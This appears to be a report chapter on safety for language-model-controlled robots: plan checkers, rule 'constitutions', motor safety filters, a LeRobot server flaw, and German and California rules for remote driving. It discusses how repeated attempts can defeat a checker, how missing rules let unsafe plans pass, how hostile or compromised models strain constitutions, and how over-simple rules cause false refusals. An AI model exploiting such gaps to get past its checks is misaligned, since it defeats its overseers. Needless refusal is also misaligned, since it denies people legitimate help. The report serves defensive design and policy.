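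This is the strongest result for a plan checker among those described here. How little the checker interfered with safe plans matters as much as the first figure, since people switch off a checker that keeps interrupting their work. However, the test covered only one wheeled robot. A robot with arms can do harm in many more ways, and a checker would need rules for those too.

A 2.5% failure rate is also less comfortable if somebody can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2.5% chance of success.

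chance of at least one success in 28 attempts = 1 − 0.975²⁸ = about 51%

If the robot ended the session and called a member of staff after three refused plans, the chance would be about 7%. Real attempts would probably not be independent, so the figures are only a guide, but they are a good reason to count refusals as well as log them.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the rules it receives, but the proof doesn't cover the rules themselves. If the map lists an oxygen store as a cupboard, the first stage may generate no rule about it, and the robot will then enter the store while following a plan that satisfies every rule it was given.

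Other designers put more of the checking into language models. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes SAFER, in which one model plans the task, a second adds safety checks and a third scores the result. Separate models can catch one another's errors, though models with similar training may miss the same ones. Each model also adds delay, and two seconds is acceptable before a delivery but far too long when the robot is about to step on someone's foot.

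### Written rules for ordinary hazards

Many dangers in a home are obvious to people but hard to list. A robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, or serve peanuts to someone allergic to them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built ASIMOV, a large test of such judgements, and used the same material to write rules for robots.

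They started with ordinary pictures from robots and head-mounted cameras. One model suggested a hazard to add, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and another edited the picture to include it. The first model then wrote situations and instructions for each picture. Other questions came from hospital reports of injuries. The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions. The part set aside for testing has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 labels from people.

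The researchers had a model condense the resulting rules into *constitutions*, plain-language lists that a robot's model reads before each request. With the best of these, the model agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or a human-written one. An automatic process that tested rules against difficult cases and reworded the rules raised agreement under another constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%.

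At 84.3%, the model still disagreed with people on roughly one question in six. The score treats rejecting a harmless instruction and accepting a dangerous one as the same kind of error, but the consequences are very different, so anyone choosing a rule set would want a separate rate for each. The questions also deliberately include unusual hazards, and a robot that folds towels all day would encounter fewer of them.

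False refusals often come from rules that are too simple. A rule against picking up chainsaws makes sense for a robot clearing a dinner table, but may wrongly stop one that is demolishing a shed. A rule to "use tools appropriately" leaves nearly every decision to the model. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed constitutions held up better when the underlying model was hostile or compromised. They don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ.

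The benchmark's name recalls the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose second law of robotics requires a robot to obey human orders unless they would harm someone, but doesn't specify which humans. A constitution can have the same gap, since a model may correctly judge that a delivery is harmless without knowing whether the person asking has any right to it. One practical advantage of plain-language rules is that a hospital manager can read them and object to them.

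### Limits the model cannot change

A model may still command a dangerous movement after its plan has passed every check, especially if it outputs joint positions directly. A *safety filter* between the model and the motors leaves safe movements unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest movement within set limits.

If a wheeled robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared and must stop at least 0.5 metres from a person, the filter can calculate the highest speed it may allow. This calculation ignores the robot's reaction time.

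highest speed = √(2 × braking × (distance − 0.5))

When a person is 0.75 metres away, the filter limits the robot to 1 metre a second. If the model commands 1.5, the filter reduces it to 1. The same limit applies whether the request came from a nurse, a poster or an intruder.

The formula gives the right answer only if its numbers are right. On a wet floor, the same robot might brake at 1 metre per second squared and stop 0.25 metres from the person instead of 0.5. A humanoid's filter has to handle many moving joints at once. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such filters guarantee safety only when their settings suit the task and the surroundings, and that all seven it tested could fail to prevent collisions.

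Simple limits on speed and force therefore still matter, with a wired stop as a last resort. Unitree's wireless flaws showed that these limits should be on a separate controller that the model's computer can't reprogram.

A person can also act as a limit. In the July version of LeRobot, someone watching a robot arm can press a key or a foot pedal when it goes wrong, then steer it with a second arm. If the second arm has motors, it first moves to match the robot's pose so that the robot doesn't jerk at the handover. The software records the correction for use in training. This method suits a laboratory, where someone is already watching the robot.

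### The server that runs the model

The models are often too large to run on the robot's own computer. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) describes how a robot keeps pausing when it has to wait for a large model between movements. *Async Inference*, by the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends running slow models on a separate server for this reason.

Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* explains how a robot using LeRobot gets its movements from a server. The robot sends its camera pictures and joint positions, and the server returns a batch of movements, typically 10 to 50. The robot requests more before it has used them all and blends the new batch with the old. If it carries out 30 movements a second and requests more when 25 of 50 remain, the new batch must arrive within about 0.8 seconds or the robot will run out.

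time for the server to answer = 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83 seconds

The robot waits if it runs out of movements before the server answers. When the answer comes in time, the server determines nearly everything the arm does. The server is itself a source of commands, with more control than a warehouse's fleet manager, which only chooses destinations.

LeRobot did not encrypt this connection or authenticate either end of it, and it unpacked incoming messages in a way that could run program code hidden in them. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore run their own programs on the server or on the computer controlling the robot. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record of this flaw, CVE-2026-25874, dates from 23 April and covers versions up to 0.5.1. It gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and credits the researcher Valentin Lobstein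 with finding it.

A robot's exposure depended on its setup. The examples in Hugging Face's tutorial use an address that only programs on the same computer can reach, which prevents other computers from connecting. But the main reason to have a server is to use a more powerful computer elsewhere, and the tutorial also covers that setup.

Fixing the flaw requires two changes. The robot and the server should each prove their identity with a certificate over an encrypted connection, and messages should use a format that can carry only data. If only the connection were secured, an intruder who took over the server could still attack every robot connected to it. Changing only the format would stop a stranger from running programs but not from sending movement commands.

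It is unclear whether Hugging Face has made either repair. VulnCheck, the security company that registered the flaw, says in its advisory of the same title that a fix was planned for version 0.6.0. Hugging Face released that version on 7 July 2026, and its announcement mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this one. OSV is a public database of faults in open-source software. On 16 July, OSV's entry on the flaw (2026) still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version and gave no fixed version, which is consistent with a repair in 0.6.0 but doesn't confirm it.

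Until somebody confirms it, owners would be wise to run the server on the robot's own computer or connect the two through an encrypted tunnel that admits only those machines. Neither measure would help if the server's model sent a harmful movement, so the robot should apply its speed and force limits to each batch of movements after it arrives from the server.

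## Laws on who may command and who must be able to stop, 2021 to 2026

Makers have mostly decided for themselves which checks their robots perform, but lawmakers are starting to decide some of this, particularly for vehicles on public roads. Four questions help to compare their rules: who is responsible while a person controls or helps the robot remotely; who must be able to stop it; what must happen when the connection is slow, lost or under attack; and what the operator must record or report.

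Germany and California both introduced detailed rules within five months. Germany's remote-driving ordinance, published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025. It covers passenger and goods vehicles driven remotely by a person. Self-driving cars, which have a technical supervisor instead of a remote driver, come under separate sections of Germany's road traffic act. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

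| Question | Germany: remotely driven vehicles | California: self-driving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The remote driver, as the legal driver, and the vehicle's keeper, who holds the permits | The manufacturer, which holds the permit |
| Who must be able to stop it? | The remote driver, any passenger, and the vehicle itself | Remote staff, and emergency crews if the vehicle has an override |
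| What must the link withstand? | Delays above 0.2 seconds, lost connections and intruders | Loss of a network, with a plan for what the vehicle then does |
| What must the operator record or report? | Who drove, the commands sent, the delay, and the 20 seconds around each incident | Crashes, immobilised vehicles, system failures and miles driven |

Some of the differences are reasonable because the jobs differ. A remote driver in Germany steers the vehicle, while most remote staff in California only advise it.

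### The person at the controls

Under the German ordinance, a remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver whenever she controls it or is supposed to, so she remains responsible even if she lets go of the wheel. The vehicle's *keeper*, usually the company that runs it, must employ and train her. The keeper also needs a permit for each vehicle from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and a permit from a state authority for the roads the vehicle may use.

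The remote driver must be at least 21, have held a European licence for that class of vehicle for three years, and meet the medical standard for people who drive passengers. A remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time, so a company cannot save on wages by assigning each driver several, as a warehouse can with its robots.

The remote driver works at a fixed control station, which must be in Germany. She takes a breath test for alcohol before her shift, and the station then monitors whether she is present and paying attention. If she leaves her seat, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop. If her attention lapses, the station warns her first. This monitoring works much like the enabling switch on a factory pendant, which stops the robot when the programmer lets go.

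California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two remote jobs. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or new goals, while a remote driver performs "part or all" of the driving in real time. Waymo's senior agents have a tool that prompts a stranded car to move forward at 2 mph. If the DMV counted this as "part" of the driving, those agents would be remote drivers and would have to meet stricter requirements.

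Both jobs require a valid driving licence. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so companies can keep using overseas staff, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no points for negligent driving. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the requirements for remote staff from test vehicles to fleets in regular service.

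The remote driver of a heavy lorry may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the remote driver of a robotaxi has no such limit. An ordinary taxi driver in California, by contrast, must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. Driving from an office is no less tiring, so this gap is hard to justify.

The German ordinance is an experiment that ends on 30 November 2030. It rests on a clause that allows temporary exceptions to road traffic law. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's note, reports that the conference of Germany's transport ministers called this basis unsuitable in October 2024, but the federal ministry went ahead. Each keeper must pay for or arrange independent research on the effects and submit a final report 36 months after registering the vehicle. The report on a vehicle registered in December 2025 would be due in December 2028, about two years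 before the rules expire.

### A slow link means a slow car

Germany limits the delay in remote driving to 0.2 seconds. The delay is the time a camera picture takes to reach the driver's screen plus the time the driver's command takes to reach the steering or brakes. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 2.8 metres in that time.

If the delay grows, the remote driver must slow down until the vehicle travels no farther during the delay than it previously did in 0.2 seconds.

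adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a driver travelling at 50 km/h must slow to 40.

50 × 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 40 km/h

If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when she reaches 40 km/h, the system repeats the calculation from that speed, which gives 32 km/h, then about 26. A brief disturbance therefore slows the vehicle only a little, while a lasting one slows it almost to a standstill. She may not exceed 80 km/h even with a perfect link.

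Waymo's reported delays add up to about 0.3 seconds for a round trip from its US centres and 0.5 seconds from the Philippines. If Waymo measures delay the same way as the German rules do, a German remote driver with those connections would have to slow from 50 km/h to 33 or 20 km/h at the first step. The limit would not apply to Waymo's agents, who only give advice.

California asks each company to give its average and maximum delays in a *safety case*, a structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. The company must also describe how it tested the vehicles with those delays. This suits remote assistance better than a single number would, and the DMV should learn figures that several companies did not give Senator Markey. But each company proposes its own limit, which outsiders can judge only if they can read the safety case.

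Germany and California differ in the same way on security. In Germany, a remote driver must log in with a personal key, and the vehicle and the control station must check each other's certificates over an encrypted connection. An independent auditor must certify the system that issues the certificates. California requires the safety case to cover cybersecurity, which the DMV defines to include remote assistance systems as well as the car. A company there can choose newer methods without waiting for a change in the law, but the DMV needs staff or consultants who can recognise a weak argument.

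### A safe place to stop

A remotely driven vehicle in Germany must detect by itself when it loses its connection or an intruder gets into the radio link, and then stop without endangering others. An attacker could exploit this to stop vehicles, much as one could trigger the surgical robot's software stop, but without the rule an intruder could drive the vehicle. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and corrected the cause.

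German and California law also define a safe stop, which both call a minimal risk condition. In Germany, the vehicle must be standing still in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on. California defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The robotaxis that stopped in the middle lanes of Wuhan's ring roads might have met California's definition, but probably not Germany's.

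To meet the German definition, a remotely driven vehicle that loses its driver must be able to steer itself out of the way as well as brake. It therefore has to be partly self-driving, but the ordinance allows simpler automation for this purpose than a self-driving car would need.

Passengers and the remote driver must each have an emergency switch. Pressing it makes the vehicle seek the same safe stop rather than lose power at once, which makes sense on a motorway. Like a Category 1 stop in a factory, the switch depends on working software, so the vehicle must also have an emergency braking system separate from the one that brings it to a safe stop.

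People in and around the vehicle must know who is driving it. A light and a sound alert passengers when remote driving begins, and a display stays on until it ends. A notice on the side window identifies the vehicle as remotely driven and gives an emergency telephone number. Home humanoids with remote operators could carry similar notices.

### Access for emergency crews

California's rules respond to robotaxis blocking ambulances and fire engines. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying for or renewing a permit to test cars without a driver must certify that it has a telephone line for emergency services. Staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds, and crews beside the car must be able to reach them as quickly through a voice link. During the San Francisco power cut, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes.

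Emergency officials can also send a *geofencing message*, which tells a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company must pass this instruction to its fleet within two minutes. That limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave, so a company can meet it while a stalled car is still in the area.

Geofencing messages are a powerful command channel because a single message redirects a whole fleet. The DMV's definition allows any commonly available means of communication and doesn't specify how the company should check the sender. Someone impersonating a dispatcher could clear a neighbourhood of robotaxis or send many of them into the same nearby streets. Two minutes is too short to start checking identities during a fire, but companies could prepare for this in advance. When an agency asks to start sending messages, a company has 30 working days to provide the necessary information,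 and could give the agency its own login at the same time.

Emergency crews may still need to move a car. The DMV requires remote staff who can immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Under this wording, a company could claim that being able to immobilise the car is enough, which would not help a fire crew blocked by a car that has already stopped. Another part of the rules closes much of this gap by requiring each company to publish instructions that enable crews to drive the car or otherwise remove it from the road, alone or with help from remote staff.

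An override that lets emergency crews control the car remains optional. If a car has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the manufacturer must train them. Huang (2026), in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, reported in July that US regulators were considering dropping the steering wheel requirement for fully driverless vehicles. Overrides will matter more if that happens, because a firefighter can't drive away a car that has no steering wheel, and an override would be the main alternative to remote staff or a tow truck.

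The 30-second and two-minute limits apply only to vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The same reform also allowed heavier driverless lorries, which are harder to push aside, on California's roads. Their manufacturers must still publish an emergency number, though it is of little use if calls aren't answered promptly.

Texas has followed a similar course. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (June 2026) reports that the state will require licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews there too.

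### What the regulator learns

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper must send the recorded data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority without delay after an incident. The record runs from ten seconds before the event to ten seconds after it, and includes the vehicle's speed and position, the commands it received, the connection delay and the name on the remote driver's certificate. An investigator can therefore identify who sent a command, which is not possible with VDA's messages for warehouse robots.

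The ten seconds after a collision are as important as those before. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the robotaxi made its final stop within nine seconds of the impact, so a recording that followed the German rule would have covered the whole sequence. California's rules require the data recorder to store sensor information for the 30 seconds before a collision, so one that kept only this minimum would have missed the car dragging a woman. Neither record would necessarily include video. The German data would have shown that the car drove on after the impact, but not that the woman was underneath.

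California relies more on regular reports. Companies must now report *immobilisations*, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. They must report how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether any of their other cars stopped at the same time. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV previously learned of such cases only from social media and the news.

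The definition still leaves out most long stops. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but people had to retrieve only about 62 cars.

share of long stops that would need a report = 62 ÷ 1,593 = about 4%

A car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drives off by itself would not have to be reported. A better rule would also require a report whenever a car blocks a lane for more than a few minutes, however it leaves.

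The new reports don't include how often remote staff help the cars, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. They also wouldn't cover a mistake like the one with the school bus in Austin, because the car neither crashed nor got stuck. A police officer who saw a similar mistake in California could issue a *notice of noncompliance* to the manufacturer. This power took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the law-firm publication Inside Global Tech, although the Assembly's briefing gives 1 January.

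These notices are weaker than traffic tickets. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the company to forward a complaint about its own car. The California State Assembly points out that the rules set no penalty and don't make clear what the DMV will do with the notices. Having the police send a copy directly to the DMV would be an easy improvement.

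The DMV can now order a company that performs badly to run a smaller fleet, cover a smaller area, operate for shorter hours or put a person in each car. Before 2026, it could only suspend or withdraw the company's permit, which is a drastic step for a fleet that sometimes blocks traffic, so in August 2023 it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet.

### Plans in Washington and Beijing

A federal law could end this variation between states. In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that his planned bill would set standards for where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long the connection delay may be and what companies must report.

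The reporting requirement would probably do the most good, because it could show how often the cars depend on people. The case for restricting where assistants work is less clear. A ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake in Austin. American police would find it harder to investigate a centre abroad, but a rule on access to records would address that directly, and a rule on delay would address slow connections.

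China was moving a mandatory national safety standard for self-driving cars through its approval process in July, according to Huang. It covers cars that may ask a person to take over and cars that, under set conditions, don't need anyone to. The standard could matter for events like the Wuhan stoppage if it requires a car to reach a safe place when its main system fails.

### Updates and robots off the road

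Germany also controls software updates to remotely driven vehicles. The keeper must report any change to the remote-driving system, and the changed vehicle may not return to public roads until the Federal Motor Transport Authority agrees.

This prevents a maker from quietly weakening a safety function, but it can slow repairs. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets strangers steer a vehicle. A keeper who installs the fix must park the vehicle and wait for approval, while one who delays can keep driving until the authority intervenes. The authority can limit this problem by suspending the vehicle's permit while it investigates. A faster procedure for urgent security fixes would remove the incentive to delay installing them.

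Robots in warehouses and homes come under other laws. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires that a supervisor be able to stop the robot remotely, is due to apply from January 2027. A wheeled warehouse robot could meet this requirement with a stop command backed by a heartbeat signal, but a humanoid would need to sit or kneel before stopping.

Duties to report vulnerabilities under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began in September 2026. Reporting a vulnerability doesn't by itself fix the robot, but a legal duty could help with companies that don't respond to outsiders, such as Energize Lab, because a regulator can put more pressure on them than an outsider can.

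### Restrictions by country of origin

Germany requires remote drivers and their equipment to be in the country, regardless of where the vehicle was built. The United States went further with drones in December 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission restricted new foreign models. DJI has challenged the restriction in court. There are also proposals to restrict Chinese ground robots.

The main argument for such restrictions is that makers keep access to robots after selling them. Inspectors can test a robot's current software but not its future updates. If a foreign government forced a maker to misuse its update channel, a patch would not remove the risk, because it would come from the same maker through the same channel. Owners may also not know about all of a maker's access, as the tunnel in the Go1 showed.

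A government also has to consider what happens if a supplier disables every robot at once. Starshield's speed limit over Ukraine shows that this worry is justified even when the government buys from an ally.

The argument against banning robots by country of origin is that origin is a poor guide to whether strangers can take over a robot. A ban on Chinese robots would have left the flaws in the American Vision 60 in place and might have encouraged police forces to buy it instead. Germany's requirements for personal keys and mutual certificates would exclude any robot that doesn't authenticate its operator, whichever country it came from. They would also exclude the Yarbo mower because of its shared administrator password.

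Restrictions on new models do little about robots already in use. Owners will use their drones for years, and a maker that has lost a market has less reason to keep fixing them. Domestic competitors also gain from a ban whether or not their robots are secure.

The two sides mostly worry about different people. Design tests are good at keeping out strangers, while restrictions by origin target the maker. Lawmakers could also use design rules to reduce the risk from the maker. Besides requiring the owner's approval for remote logins, as with Ana's vacuum, they could require robots to accept only updates signed by both the maker and an independent laboratory, so that the maker alone could no longer change the robot. Germany already has part of what this would require, since a keeper must give the authority access to software and algorithms on request.

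The value of a second signature depends on how well the signer inspects the code, and a skilled maker could hide a harmful function in millions of lines. Armed forces and police have good reason to avoid that risk by restricting purchases by origin, provided they also test what they buy instead. Germany's ordinance exempts both from its requirements where their official duties make this necessary, which leaves the testing to them. For vacuums, mowers and hospital robots, design rules would probably protect more people than origin restrictions, because nearly all known takeovers of such robots were by strangers who had found a missing check.
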